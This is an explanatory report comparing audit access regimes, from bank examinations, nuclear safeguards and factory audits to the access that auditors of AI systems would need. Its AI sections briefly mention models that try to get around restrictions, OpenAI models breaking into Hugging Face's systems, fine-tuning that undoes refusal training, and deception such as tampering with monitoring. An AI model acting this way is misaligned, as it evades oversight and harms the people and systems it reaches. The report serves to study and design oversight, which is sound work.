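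The examiners usually announce a visit and send a list of the documents they want. This gives a dishonest bank time to prepare. But to hide a failing loan, it would have to change the loan file, the payment history and the ledger so that they still agreed, and the borrower would still have copies of the original papers. Examiners can also see more than a UK company auditor can, because a US bank can show them legally privileged documents without losing the right to withhold those documents from others.

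Anyone who corruptly obstructs an examination of a US bank can go to prison for up to five years. Section 481 also covers companies affiliated with a bank, such as its parent. If an affiliate refuses an examination, the bank can lose its charter.

The European Central Bank (ECB) directly supervises the largest banks in the euro area. Its inspectors can enter a bank's business premises, examine and copy its records, and require its staff to explain them. They can also interview other people who consent. The ECB normally announces inspections but may arrive without warning when necessary. If a bank resists, national authorities must help the inspectors, for example by sealing rooms or records, and some countries require a judge's approval first.

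The ECB's 2018 guide to on-site inspections lists interviews, samples of files and "walk-throughs" among the inspectors' methods. In a walk-through, an inspector follows a single case through the bank, such as a mortgage from the customer's application to the final entry in the ledger. She talks to the people who handle each step and looks at the screens they use. If the bank's manual requires a second employee to approve every large loan, she can find out whether that employee reads the application or just clicks "approve".

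### Nuclear safeguards

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states do not divert nuclear material from peaceful uses to weapons. A state with a comprehensive safeguards agreement declares its nuclear material and keeps accounts of it. Inspectors add receipts to the opening stock, subtract shipments, and compare the result with the closing stock. If a plant began with 100 kilograms of plutonium, received 20 and shipped 30, it should have 90 left. If the inspectors measure only 88, they have to find out whether the missing 2 kilograms are a measurement error or a theft. The IAEA uses 8 kilograms of plutonium as the approximate amount needed for one bomb.

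Under these agreements, routine inspections cover the accounts and agreed "strategic points", which are places where measurements give enough information to follow the material through the plant, such as the entrance to a fuel store. Seals and cameras record what happens between visits. The state can reject an individual inspector and send its own officials to accompany the others, as long as the officials do not delay or obstruct the inspectors.

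The IAEA normally gives 24 hours' notice of routine inspections at plants that handle plutonium or uranium enriched to higher levels, and a week's notice elsewhere. It may carry out some routine inspections without notice. Inspectors can question a plant's operators, but the standard agreements do not let them compel anyone to be interviewed.

These rules did not prevent Iraq from running a secret weapons programme in the 1980s. Inspectors regularly visited the declared facilities at Tuwaitha, a research centre near Baghdad. After the 1991 Gulf War, they learned that Iraq had been working on uranium enrichment at undeclared facilities, some on the same site. They had checked Iraq's accounts at the agreed points, but the accounts did not include this work.

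The IAEA drew up the Additional Protocol in 1997, a further agreement that states can choose to accept. It gives inspectors access to any place on a nuclear site, and to other locations such as uranium mines. Inspectors usually give 24 hours' notice, but two hours or less can be enough if they are already at the site. They can also wipe surfaces with cloths and have laboratories test the cloths for traces of nuclear material. In 2003 Iran delayed sampling at Kalaye Electric, a workshop in Tehran, and renovated the building in the meantime. Laboratories still found particles of enriched uranium in the samples.

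The IAEA cannot force a state to grant access. If a state refuses, the agency's governing board can report it to the United Nations Security Council, which then has to agree on what to do. In 1992 North Korea declared that it had separated a small amount of plutonium once. The IAEA's samples suggested that it had done so several times, and in February 1993 the agency asked to inspect two more sites. North Korea refused, and in April the board reported it to the Security Council. Without access to the two sites, the IAEA could not work out how much plutonium the country had.

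The IAEA's annual conclusions depend on its access. For a state that has only the comprehensive agreement, it can conclude at most that the *declared* nuclear material remained in peaceful use. If the state also has an Additional Protocol in force, and the agency has found no sign of diversion or undeclared activities, it can conclude the same about *all* of the state's nuclear material. With limited access, the IAEA can still give a narrower positive conclusion, whereas a financial auditor may have to qualify her opinion.

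### Testing children's products

Some audits examine the product itself. Under US law, an accredited independent laboratory must test every toy intended for children aged 12 or under. The manufacturer sends samples, and the laboratory checks them against the applicable safety rules. It may measure the lead in the paint, or drop, twist and pull a toy for toddlers to see whether small parts come off.

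Testing the product is enough because the rules concern physical properties that the laboratory can measure. A toy's lead content does not depend on what its designers intended, and toys from the same production run should be much alike. The laboratory can also destroy its samples, and so learn things that a factory inspector might never learn by looking at the finished toy.

The tests are less useful if production changes after the laboratory receives its samples. In 2007 Mattel recalled large numbers of Chinese-made toys because suppliers had used paint with too much lead. A sample with the approved paint would have passed, even if the supplier used a different paint the following month. Congress made independent testing compulsory in 2008. The rules now require new tests after any material change to a product, and periodic tests even if nothing changes, usually at least once a year. They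 still depend on the manufacturer to notice a change, and a supplier may not report a switch to cheaper paint.

### Why the rules differ

The regimes differ partly because they test different claims. A toy maker claims that its product has certain properties, which a laboratory can measure. A company's accounts describe what it owned on a particular day, so an auditor can compare the stock with the list for that day. A nursing home claims to look after its residents day and night, but inspectors can observe only a small part of this, so they also need charts and interviews. The IAEA has the hardest claim to check, that a state has no undeclared nuclear material. No single document or building can show this, so the IAEA needs access beyond the places where the state says its material is.

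Checks are more frequent where conditions can change quickly. A laboratory report on a toy can remain useful for a year if the materials stay the same. The IAEA has traditionally aimed to detect a diversion of separated plutonium within about a month, because a state could quickly turn the plutonium into a weapon. For low-enriched uranium, which needs much more processing, the goal has been a year. In US slaughterhouses, where different animals come through all day, federal inspectors examine the animals before slaughter and the carcasses afterwards.

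How much notice an auditor can safely give depends on how long the auditee would need to hide a problem. A nursing home can bring in extra staff within hours, so even a day's warning could spoil the inspection. A day's notice does less harm to IAEA inspections because uranium particles are hard to remove from a building. But even two hours may be too long if the evidence is a machine that fits on a truck. Bank examiners can give more notice because other people hold copies of many of the records.

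These reasons do not account for every rule. Companies can hide financial fraud for years, yet they choose and pay their auditors and usually know when the auditors will visit. The limits on the IAEA's access came largely from negotiation, since states were unwilling to let foreign inspectors go wherever they liked. Some regimes also widened auditors' access only after failing. Price Waterhouse at McKesson & Robbins and the IAEA in Iraq had both largely followed the accepted procedures of the time, which did not require them to look where they might have discovered the deception.

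## What studies show about access and the quality of audits

Researchers have rarely been able to run the ideal study of access, which would take a few hundred similar companies, give the auditors of half of them wider access, and check every audit against what had really happened inside the company. Most have instead relied on differences in access that arose from government decisions or inspection schedules. The auditors with better access often differed in other ways too, such as having a stronger regulator behind them, which makes the effect of access hard to isolate.

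### Auditors whom the PCAOB could not inspect

The PCAOB inspects an audit firm by choosing some of its audits and reading the working papers, in which auditors record what they checked and concluded. US law requires foreign firms that audit US-listed companies to submit to these inspections, but some governments have kept the inspectors out. In *Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?* (2016), Phillip Lamoreaux used these refusals to compare auditors the PCAOB could inspect with those it could not.

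The auditors whom the PCAOB could inspect issued more going-concern opinions, which warn that a company may not survive the coming year, than those it could not inspect. They also reported serious weaknesses in companies' financial controls more often. Their clients did less earnings management, which is the use of accounting choices to make profits look better or steadier than they are.

Countries that admit US inspectors may also have stricter courts or better local audit regulators, which could improve audits without the PCAOB. Two of Lamoreaux's results are evidence against this explanation. He found no observable difference between the two groups before PCAOB inspections began, and the later difference appeared in countries both with and without a local audit regulator. But governments decided for themselves whether to admit the inspectors, so other changes in those countries could have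 contributed.

The study's measures of quality are also indirect. For example, a nervous auditor might add a going-concern warning to the accounts of a healthy company. And the PCAOB can fine an audit firm or bar it from auditing US-listed companies, so the comparison cannot show how auditors would respond to inspectors who had full access but no power to penalise them.

Fung, Raman and Zhu (2017), in *Does the PCAOB international inspection program improve audit quality*, looked at companies from 55 countries that were not listed in the United States but used auditors registered with the PCAOB. An auditor's first PCAOB inspection improved its audits of these companies too, by more than the threat of inspection alone had. The PCAOB has no authority over such audits, so the most likely reason is that the auditors changed how they worked in general. If so, inspecting a sample of an auditor's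 files can also improve audits that the inspectors do not review.

### The dispute over China and Hong Kong

China was the most important country to refuse foreign inspections. Its government said that working papers could contain state secrets and that inspections on its territory infringed its sovereignty. The refusal also affected Hong Kong firms when their clients did business on the mainland. A revised Chinese securities law, in force from March 2020, forbade anyone to hand securities documents to foreign regulators without official approval.

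A month later Luckin Coffee, a Chinese chain listed on the Nasdaq exchange, disclosed that employees had invented about $300 million in sales. The case made Congress more impatient with China, but it is weak evidence about inspections because Luckin's auditor said it had found the fake transactions during its own work. The Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act became law in December 2020. It bans US trading in a company's shares if the PCAOB has been unable to inspect its auditor for three years in a row, which Congress later cut to two. In December 2021 the PCAOB determined that it could not completely inspect firms in mainland China or Hong Kong, which started the count of years.

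China signed an agreement with the PCAOB in August 2022. The PCAOB used the phrase "complete access" for three rights. Its staff could choose which firms and audits to examine without consulting the Chinese authorities. They could see full, unredacted working papers and keep the information they needed. They could also interview and take testimony from anyone who had worked on the audits. For a few items, such as personal data, the inspectors agreed to view the information without keeping it.

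More than 30 PCAOB staff then spent nine weeks in Hong Kong testing the agreement on two firms, KPMG Huazhen in mainland China and PwC in Hong Kong. They did not need to work on the mainland because the files and people could be brought to Hong Kong. In December 2022 the PCAOB announced that it had obtained complete access and withdrew its earlier determinations.

The PCAOB's reports, published in May 2023, described serious deficiencies in seven of the eight audits it had reviewed, including all four at KPMG Huazhen. Such a deficiency means that the auditor had too little evidence for its opinion, though the company's accounts may still be right. The results show that investors had relied for years on audits with large gaps that no US inspector could discover. They do not show that Chinese audits were unusually bad or had been getting worse while the inspectors were shut out, because the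 PCAOB tends to pick riskier audits and said that the results resembled those of first inspections in other countries. In November 2023, the PCAOB fined PwC's firms in mainland China and Hong Kong $7 million in total after more than 1,000 staff had shared answers to internal training tests.

The trading ban has never taken effect. The PCAOB reassesses its access at least once a year, and a new finding of obstruction would restart the two-year count. Inspectors can have full access and make little use of it. *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, September 2026) raised this concern about the inspection programme as a whole. It cited cuts in the PCAOB's staff and budget and a new board that may press inspectors to be lenient with the largest firms. It also quoted a major law firm's view that there had never been a better time for audit firms to challenge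 inspection findings.

### Warning the auditee

Hospitals in the English National Health Service (NHS) used to receive "unannounced" cleanliness inspections with 48 hours' notice. In response to freedom of information requests, two hospital organisations disclosed that they had known two to five months ahead. In *Evidence Points To 'Gaming' At Hospitals*, Toffolutti, McKee and Stuckler (2017) checked whether wards were cleaner around inspections. They matched the dates of inspections at 205 hospitals between 2011 and 2014 with a survey that asked patients how clean their room or ward had been.

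In inspection months, 81.5% of patients gave the top rating, compared with 71.9% in other months. Statistical adjustment reduced the gap to about 8 percentage points. The adjusted gap was 11 points in hospitals that hired private cleaning companies. In hospitals with their own cleaners, it was under 3 points, too small to distinguish from chance. Contractors could lose their contracts after a bad inspection, so this pattern fits the idea that cleaners were preparing for the inspectors.

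The size of the effect is less certain. About 93% of the answers came from patients who had stayed between June and August, while most inspections took place in the first half of the year, so relatively few patients were in hospital during one. When Toffolutti and colleagues compared each hospital only with itself, the gap shrank to about 2.5 points, and it was no longer statistically significant when they excluded places with few respondents. Patients also judge what they can see, so they may miss bacteria on surfaces such as bed rails.

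Evidence from US nursing homes is stronger, because the homes must submit payroll records of their staffing for every day. Chen and Dillender (2025), in *Government Monitoring of Health Care Quality*, used these records to see what changed when inspectors came. At the peak of the response, an average home had 10 more hours of nurses' work and nearly 7 more hours of assistants' work than on a comparable day. New admissions fell by 9%. Homes also sent more residents away temporarily, mostly to hospitals, which left fewer people for staff to look after. Staffing returned to normal the day after the inspection ended. The official start dates of inspections are unreliable, so Chen and Dillender could not tell whether homes had prepared in advance or called for help when the inspectors arrived.

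Homes can also guess roughly when the next visit is due. Gandhi, Olenski and Shi (2026), in *Predictably Unpredictable Inspections*, found that 74% of inspections came between 40 and 60 weeks after the previous one. Homes reduced their effort after an inspection and increased it as the next one became likely, and residents were more likely to die when effort was low. Gandhi and colleagues estimate that the same number of inspections at unpredictable times would save about 10% more lives than the current system, the same gain as from increasing inspections by 10%. Regulators would, however, have slightly older information about some homes. The estimate comes from a model of how homes would respond, so the effect of a real schedule change could differ.

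Inspections can overstate the quality of every nursing home and still rank the homes roughly correctly. Chen and Dillender compared patients who lived closer to a highly rated home with patients who lived closer to a poorly rated one, since distance affects where people go but probably not how ill they are. A stay in a home with an above-average inspection rating lowered the risk of death within 90 days by 0.8 percentage points, or about 5%. The ratings were more informative among homes that added fewer staff for inspections.

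Three studies in Denmark and the Netherlands, however, found that whether a visit was announced made little difference to the number of problems inspectors discovered. For *Unannounced, compared with announced inspections* (Klerks, Ketelaars and Robben, 2013), Dutch inspectors visited nursing homes unannounced and returned later for an announced visit. The unannounced visits revealed no more risks, and no different ones, but gave the inspectors a better view of the care itself. Announced visits worked better for examining how a home was organised. The study was exploratory, and because the unannounced visit always came first, the homes may have changed before the second visit.

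Ehlers, Simonsen and colleagues (2017), in *Unannounced versus Announced Hospital Surveys*, ran a randomised trial in 23 Danish hospitals. They gave every hospital a date for a meeting with management, so all the hospitals expected inspectors two days before that date. At 12 of them, the inspectors came about three months earlier than expected. Across 16,202 ratings, the two groups' compliance with the standards differed by 0.6 percentage points, which chance could easily explain. But the hospitals knew that the results would stay private and would not affect their accreditation, so they had little reason to prepare for the expected visit. Over 95% of ratings were also at the top of the scale, which left inspectors few faults to find in either group.

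The Dutch public health institute RIVM got a similar result in spot checks of 60 drug companies, and thought the companies' strict quality controls were the likely reason. In Finland, *Factors affecting effectiveness of food control inspections in food production establishments* did find differences in grades between announced and unannounced visits, but the data did not allow a statistical test. The paper recommended more unannounced inspections.

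These results suggest that the effect of a warning depends on how much an auditee has to lose, as well as on how quickly it can hide a problem. A US nursing home has much to lose from a bad inspection, while the Danish hospitals had almost nothing to lose in the trial.

### Factory audits

In June 2000, Dara O'Rourke, an MIT researcher who had inspected more than 100 factories in Asia, accompanied auditors from PricewaterhouseCoopers (PwC) to a garment factory near Shanghai with 300 workers and one in Seoul with 60. PwC had carried out over 6,000 factory audits the year before, for clients such as Nike and Disney. The auditors had free access to both factories but still missed a great deal. *Monitoring the Monitors* (O'Rourke, 2000) describes what they saw, whom they asked, and what they reported.

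The factory managers controlled much of the evidence. In Shanghai, they typed the wage and hour figures into PwC's spreadsheet themselves. The auditors picked 25 workers to interview but gave the list to the factory manager, then questioned each worker for 7 to 10 minutes in a manager's office. In Seoul, the factory's president wrote down the workers' names and brought each one to a hallway next to the workroom. The auditors had asked for time cards at the opening meeting, which gave the factory time to alter them.

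PwC reported some problems in Shanghai, including locked exits and excessive overtime, but it recorded no violation of workers' right to organise, even though management ran the factory's union. In Seoul it rated working hours as acceptable, although the factory neither recorded overtime nor paid for it. The auditors there also overlooked a spot cleaner called Benzol, a trade name for benzene, which causes cancer. O'Rourke found the same cleaner in a factory near Jakarta that PwC had audited.

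More access would not have solved all of this. In Seoul, one of the auditors interviewed a woman who used the cleaner but did not ask her about it. He skipped the questions about unions because the factory had no union. The auditors were accountants with brief training in labour inspections, and they carried no equipment for measuring noise or heat. O'Rourke's account therefore mixes at least three possible causes: filtered access, lack of skill, and reluctance to find fault.

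Randy Rankin, who led this work at PwC, told The Harvard Crimson (2000) that O'Rourke had somehow projected two visits onto 6,000. He was right that two visits cannot show how often PwC's auditors missed violations. The auditors may have done better than usual on those visits, since PwC knew months ahead that an outside expert would be watching. The Indonesian case is weaker evidence, because O'Rourke never saw PwC's reports on that factory and relied on conversations with Nike and Reebok. PwC staff reportedly said that their client had paid them to check only the management's documents there, which would mean the failure was due to the audit's limited scope.

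Later disasters suggest that the problem extended beyond PwC and continued after 2000. Partners for Dignity & Rights' *Checking Boxes, Cheating Workers* (2025) lists workplaces that auditors had visited and approved, including a factory in Bangladesh whose collapse killed more than 1,100 people and one in Pakistan where a fire killed over 250. This is a campaigning report about failures, so it does not show how many audits succeed.

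Short, Toffel and Hugill, in *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, studied nearly 17,000 supplier audits. Auditors reported fewer violations when the supplier paid for the audit than when the buyer did. They also reported fewer when they had less training or had audited the same factory before. Suppliers that pay for their own audits might run better factories, which could explain why auditors found fewer violations there. Ruling this out would require changing who pays the auditor while keeping the factories the same.

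### The Gujarat trial

*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year trial of pollution audits at 473 industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat. The state requires its dirtier plants to hire private auditors, who visit for about a day in each of three seasons and measure pollutants in the plant's air and water. About half the plants in the trial went on hiring and paying auditors as before.

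For the other half, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them from a central fund. The fee was 45,000 rupees, while plants in the first group reported paying about 24,000. Independent engineers repeated a random fifth of the auditors' measurements, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning the plant. In the second year, the most accurate auditors also earned more.

Under the old system, 29% of audits reported pollution below the legal limit when it was actually above it, and a suspicious number of readings fell just under the limit. The new rules cut these false passes by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under the old and new rules at the same time, and the same people, with the same training, reported more truthfully at the plants to which the researchers had assigned them. Pollution also fell at plants audited under the new rules, mostly at the worst polluters.

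Auditors in both groups had the same access to the plants and could sample the air and water on dates arranged beforehand. Yet the regulator considered the reports produced under the old system useless for enforcement. Many auditors under that system probably did not use their access. Plants often paid them less than the cost of taking and testing the samples, which suggests that some auditors made up their results.

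The trial tested its changes as a package, so Duflo and colleagues could not say how much each part contributed, though they give some non-experimental evidence that the bonuses for accuracy helped. The lottery and the central fund made auditors more independent, but the higher fee also paid for work that they had been skipping, and the repeat measurements let the regulator catch them if they still skipped it. An independent auditor who received 24,000 rupees and expected no checks might also have skipped the work.

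Raji and colleagues suspect that access matters only when the auditor is independent. The Gujarat results are consistent with this, since access achieved little while plants chose and paid their auditors. Testing whether access helps independent auditors would require a trial in which equally independent auditors had different amounts of access. Lamoreaux's study comes closest, because the PCAOB does not depend on the firms it inspects and its access varied by country. The results suggest that access helps an independent inspector, although the variation in access was not random.

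### What could carry over to AI

An AI company could filter evidence much as the managers in Shanghai did, by exporting the data for an evaluator, choosing which employees she may interview, or sitting in on the interviews. If the company also chooses and pays her, she has the same reasons as an auditor in Gujarat to report a result just inside the limit. The same remedies could also apply to AI audits. A second team could repeat a random sample of her tests, as long as the company kept the same version of the model available, and this would probably cost less than sending engineers back to a dye works. A regulator of AI auditors would need to read their working papers, which would contain the companies' secrets. The view-only arrangement in Hong Kong is one precedent for that kind of access.

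Staging may be a bigger problem in AI than in the studies of hospitals and nursing homes. A nursing home has to pay for extra nurses, so it sends them home once the inspectors leave. An AI company that wanted to mislead a tester could give her a more cautious version of its model for months at almost no cost. Daily payroll records exposed the nursing homes because they also covered days without an inspector. The nearest equivalent in AI would be logs showing which version of a model served customers each day, which an auditor could compare with the version she tested.

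The findings about what inspectors noticed on the spot are harder to apply to AI companies. An inspector walking through a factory can see that a worker handling dye has no gloves, but in an AI company's office she would mostly see people at screens. A surprise visit would reveal little unless she could also open the logs or test the live system before anyone had time to change them.

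## What there is to open in an AI system

An AI company can show an auditor much more than a model. Brundage and colleagues list over 30 types of non-public access, from querying a model to reading board minutes. Most of them concern the model, data, documents, logs, live internal systems or staff. A company can give access to any one of these without giving access to the others.

### The model

With black-box access, an auditor sends inputs to a model and reads its outputs, as any user of a chatbot does. Grey-box access also gives the auditor some information about what happens inside the model, and white-box access gives all of it. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) uses these definitions and takes the terms from software testing.

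A black-box test can prove that a fault exists but not that there are none, because nobody can try every possible input. Suppose an auditor sends a chatbot 1,000 questions, drawn at random from those users typically ask, and gets no harmful answers. The true rate of harmful answers could still be about 0.3%, or 3,000 a day if users ask a million questions daily. She also learns little about how the chatbot answers unusual questions, such as those attackers design.

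Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, argue that every auditor should have at least black-box access, because it yields evidence about the specific system under audit. The auditor can try situations that have not yet arisen, and she can reuse her tests when the company changes the model's design. Cen and Alur also write that the results are guaranteed to match how the system would behave in practice, but this is true only if the company gives her the same version it deploys, with the same settings.

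Grey-box access often includes the probabilities a language model uses to choose each word. The model gives every possible next word a score, called a logit, and turns the scores into probabilities. Suppose a model begins its reply to a dangerous request with "Sure" once in 1,000 attempts. An auditor who sees only the replies would have to ask thousands of times to estimate this rate, but one who sees the probabilities can read it after a single attempt.

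White-box access covers a model's weights, activations and gradients. Activations are the intermediate values the model computes while processing an input. Gradients show how the output would change if an input or a weight changed slightly, so an auditor can use them to search systematically for inputs that make the model fail.

Activations can reveal information that the model's answers do not. Casper and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that may flatter users by agreeing with their politics. An auditor who sees only the answers can only collect examples. If she could show that the activations contain no information about whether a user is conservative or liberal, she would have stronger evidence that the chatbot does not adapt to the user's politics. But the methods for this are still imperfect, and she cannot learn from the weights what the company's managers knew or intended.

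Some auditors may also fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a small set of examples. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but Casper and colleagues cite studies in which a few harmful examples almost entirely undid this training. An auditor can fine-tune a model to find out what a thief or a customer could get it to do. She must then check that the model already had the abilities it shows and did not learn them from her examples.

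A company can save an auditor some work by providing a "helpful-only" version of its model, which it has not trained to refuse requests. This version shows what could happen if the safeguards failed, but not how the public product behaves. For that, the auditor needs the deployed version with its filters, instructions and connected tools, since changing any of these can alter the risk even when the weights stay the same.

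Researchers define the labels for access differently. Casper and colleagues count fine-tuning as white-box access. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, count it as grey-box unless the auditor can also set the training objective. They count reading a model's chain of thought as black-box, while Brundage and colleagues count it as grey-box. Brundage and colleagues also include training data in white-box access, but Casper and colleagues put data, code and documents in a separate category, "outside-the-box" access. Readers of a report that mentions only "grey-box access" therefore can't tell exactly what the auditor could do.

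An AI model is neither a record nor premises. Testing one is most like testing a toy in a laboratory, and both tests have the same weakness because the maker may choose the sample.

### Training and test data

Training data are records of what went into an AI system, though most were not written to describe the company's conduct. An auditor can check whether the data include illegal or private material, whether some groups of people hardly appear, and whether the company had the right to use the data. Researchers who searched public data sets in wide use found hateful content and child-abuse material that others had overlooked.

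Models trained on the same data can behave differently, because their behaviour also depends on the type of model, the training method, the settings and even the random starting values of the weights. For example, two teams could use the same 10,000 past job applications to build tools that predict who will do well. One tool might rely mostly on test scores and the other on unbroken employment. Both could be equally accurate overall and still reject different people. Cen and Alur conclude that it is often impossible to determine a system's behaviour from its training data, and that strict rules about the data's properties are easy to circumvent for the same reason.

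Test data are the questions or cases a company used to test its model. An auditor can read them to check whether the company tested what it claims to have tested. For example, a company that reports that its chatbot gives safe medical advice might have tested it only in English. If the auditor also has the training data, she can check whether the test questions appear there. If they do, the model may have memorised the answers.

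### Documents and risk assessments

Technical documents describe how a company built and tested a model and which safeguards it added. A risk assessment sets out how the model could cause harm and why the company considers the risk acceptable. These are ordinary records, and an auditor can use them to learn about decisions that left no trace in the model.

Cen and Alur give the example of Facebook's News Feed algorithm, which around 2017 gave reactions, such as the angry face, five times the weight of a "like". The company's data scientists found that posts that drew angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation, but Facebook did not detect the problem until 2019. An auditor who read the training objective in 2017 could have asked why reactions counted for so much, but could not have predicted from that document alone how users would respond.

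Different types of document let an auditor draw different conclusions, according to *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025). Policies and organisation charts show what the company intends. Detailed procedures show whether it has designed its controls well. To learn whether staff follow the procedures, the auditor needs to read incident records, interview people or watch the work being done. Gomez and colleagues cite audits of the Boeing 737 MAX, which found that the company had systematically failed to follow its documented procedures.

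Documents can be enough to answer a narrow question. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed how OpenAI had tested whether someone could fine-tune its model gpt-oss-120b to reach dangerous capabilities. METR worked from a description of the tests and did not run any itself. It could judge the method and recommend improvements, but such a review cannot confirm the results.

### HireVue: documents without data or a model

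The audit that HireVue commissioned of its hiring software shows that documents can support few conclusions about how a model behaves. ORCAA, the consultancy that carried out the audit, gives its own account in *Description of Algorithmic Audit* (2020). It looked at one use of HireVue's ready-made assessments in April and May 2020. The software scored candidates in eight areas, such as communication and adaptability, based on their video interviews and their performance in games. The employer interviewed the highest-ranked candidates, rejected the lowest-ranked and had a person review the rest.

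ORCAA read HireVue's documents on how the company built, validated and tested its algorithms. It interviewed HireVue's data scientists, psychologists, lawyers and product staff. It also spoke to a client, a researcher on AI fairness, and organisations representing minority and neuro-atypical candidates.

Brookings' *Auditing employment algorithms for discrimination* points out that ORCAA did not test HireVue's data or models. ORCAA also did not cover custom assessments, which HireVue builds around a client's own measures, such as sales. It accepted HireVue's assurances about data security and about which promised improvements HireVue had made.

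The audit did lead to one specific discovery. HireVue's software set aside about 5% of videos for human scoring because they seemed to contain too little to score. An analysis prompted by the audit found that this rate differed between ethnic groups, largely because minority candidates more often gave very short answers, such as "I don't know." HireVue then let the algorithm score these answers, which closed the gap in how often videos were set aside. ORCAA ran no tests of its own to check whether the algorithm scored the short answers fairly.

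ORCAA concluded that the assessments "work as advertised with regard to fairness and bias issues". Its evidence supports the narrower conclusion that HireVue had a written procedure for detecting bias, which would meet the main US legal standard if staff followed it and the figures were correct. In *Industry leadership*, its announcement of the results, HireVue called the audited assessment "representative", although ORCAA had warned that the use it examined was not necessarily representative of the company's business.

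Fortune's *HireVue drops facial monitoring amid A.I. algorithm audit* (2021) reported that some groups may feel less comfortable than others when software judges an interview. HireVue could see who abandoned an assessment halfway, but it had no data on people who gave up before starting, so an auditor with access to its data would still have missed them.

Researchers from Northeastern University had better evidence when they audited Pymetrics. They received documents, data and source code, and examined seven models, some of them picked at random from recent clients. They also invented applicants to test how the software handled unusual cases. This let them check the company's bias tests themselves, though they did not publish the figures for finished models. The *AI Explainability Statement* (2025) reports that HireVue now routinely has third parties audit its tools.

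### Logs

Usage logs record what people asked of a model and what it did, and incident logs record failures that the company noticed. An auditor can use these records to find out how often a safety filter blocked a request, which version of the model answered, and how long the company took to respond to a failure, none of which she can learn by testing the model today.

Auditors can use logs of computing use to find work that a company has not disclosed. If the company's chips ran for 10 million hours in total and its declared projects account for 7 million, the auditor can ask about the other 3 million. Brundage and colleagues call this compute accounting and consider it hard to do well. It is one of the few ways to look for a secret model.

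Logs can have gaps, like other records, and they can be too long for people to read. In 2026, outside evaluators investigated how OpenAI's models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The evaluators had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable, as Charnock and colleagues describe in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*. The evaluators also could not query the model involved, so they could not test their explanations on it.

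### Live internal systems and staff

AI companies use their own models to write code and do research, sometimes before the public can use them and with wider permissions. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* points out that outside testing reveals little about this use. The tester may learn that the model sometimes tries to get around restrictions, but not whether the company would notice. To find out, she needs to see the monitoring system and the models' permissions. With the company's agreement, she could stage a forbidden action and check whether the alarm reached someone who acted on it.

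A live system is the closest thing a software company has to a factory floor, so access to one has much the same strengths and gaps as a site visit. Auditors could also use the system remotely, though Charnock and colleagues prefer that they work at the company's offices.

Staff can tell an auditor why the company made a decision, which documents are out of date and what people do when a deadline approaches. Interviews are most useful when the auditor can compare the answers with other evidence. METR did this when it reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk that its models might sabotage people's work. According to Gomez and colleagues, METR combined interviews with written answers and a checklist, then assessed where the evidence was strong and where it was limited.

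### An example: auditing a hiring tool

Suppose an employer uses a tool to choose applicants for interview, and an auditor receives the records of 100 applicants from each of two groups. The tool selected 30% of group A and 24% of group B, a ratio of 0.8. US regulators use a four-fifths rule as a practical test for discrimination, under which a ratio below 0.8 is a warning sign, so the tool just passes.

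This sample is too small to show whether the tool favours either group. The 95% margin of error on the 6-point gap is 1.96 × √(0.30 × 0.70/100 + 0.24 × 0.76/100), or about 12 percentage points, so the true gap could be anywhere from 18 points in favour of group A to 6 points in favour of group B. With 2,500 records per group and the same selection rates, the margin falls to about 2.5 points, and the auditor can be confident that the tool selects group A more often.

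The larger sample still does not show whether the tool meets the four-fifths rule, because the true ratio could plausibly be anywhere from 0.73 to 0.88. If the tool had selected one fewer person from group B, it would have failed. HireVue's procedure, as ORCAA described it, blocked a model only if the difference was both statistically significant and large enough to matter in practice, and a tool like this one would be on the borderline.

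New York City requires an annual bias audit of such tools. The auditor must calculate selection or scoring rates and ratios like the one above, normally from historical data. Cen and Alur note that the auditor is not allowed to guess an applicant's race or sex, so people who did not state it are left out of the analysis. The rules do not specify what access to the tool the auditor should have.

If she can query the tool, she can look for a cause. She submits the same application twice, once with a two-year career break and once without, and repeats this for several hundred applications. If the break lowers the score every time, and more people in group B have taken one, this would explain at least part of the gap. She still would not know whether people with career breaks do the job any worse, or whether the developer knew about the effect.

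An auditor could answer both questions from the developer's documents. They might show that the developer trained the tool to predict who would stay for two years, noticed the effect of career breaks during testing, and left it in because removing it made the predictions slightly worse. The employer would then have to defend a deliberate choice.

The logs could change the result. Suppose they show that the developer updated the tool in July, halfway through the 2,500 records for each group. Before the update, the tool selected 30% of each group. Since then, it has selected 30% of group A and 18% of group B. The ratio for the whole year is still 0.8, but the ratio for the version now in use is 0.6, well below the legal threshold.

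With access to the model's internals, the auditor can check whether it infers an applicant's group from other details, such as a postcode. If she can read the group from the activations, the model has that information, though it may not use it to score applicants. She can then suppress the information inside the model and see whether the scores change. She can also compute a checksum of the weights, a short code that changes if the file does, and compare it with the checksum of the file on the employer's live system. If they match, she has examined the model in use.

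### Proposed levels of access

Brundage and colleagues specify what access auditors would need at each of their four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). Each level adds to the access required at the level below.

| Level | Duration | Main access | What the auditor could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months | Black-box queries to several versions; chains of thought and logits; some documents; key staff | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment |
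| AAL-2 | Months | Grey-box access; samples of logs; some training data; incident information; staff from several departments | Problems outside the samples; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3 | Several years | White-box access to all models; training data; detailed logs; all relevant staff and decisions | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring |
| AAL-4 | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs; full access for several audit teams; short-notice inspections | Entirely new methods of evasion |

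They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for companies with the most capable models, and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for those furthest ahead. They roughly estimate that an audit costs $300,000 to $600,000 at AAL-1, $1 million or more at AAL-2, and several million dollars a year at higher levels.

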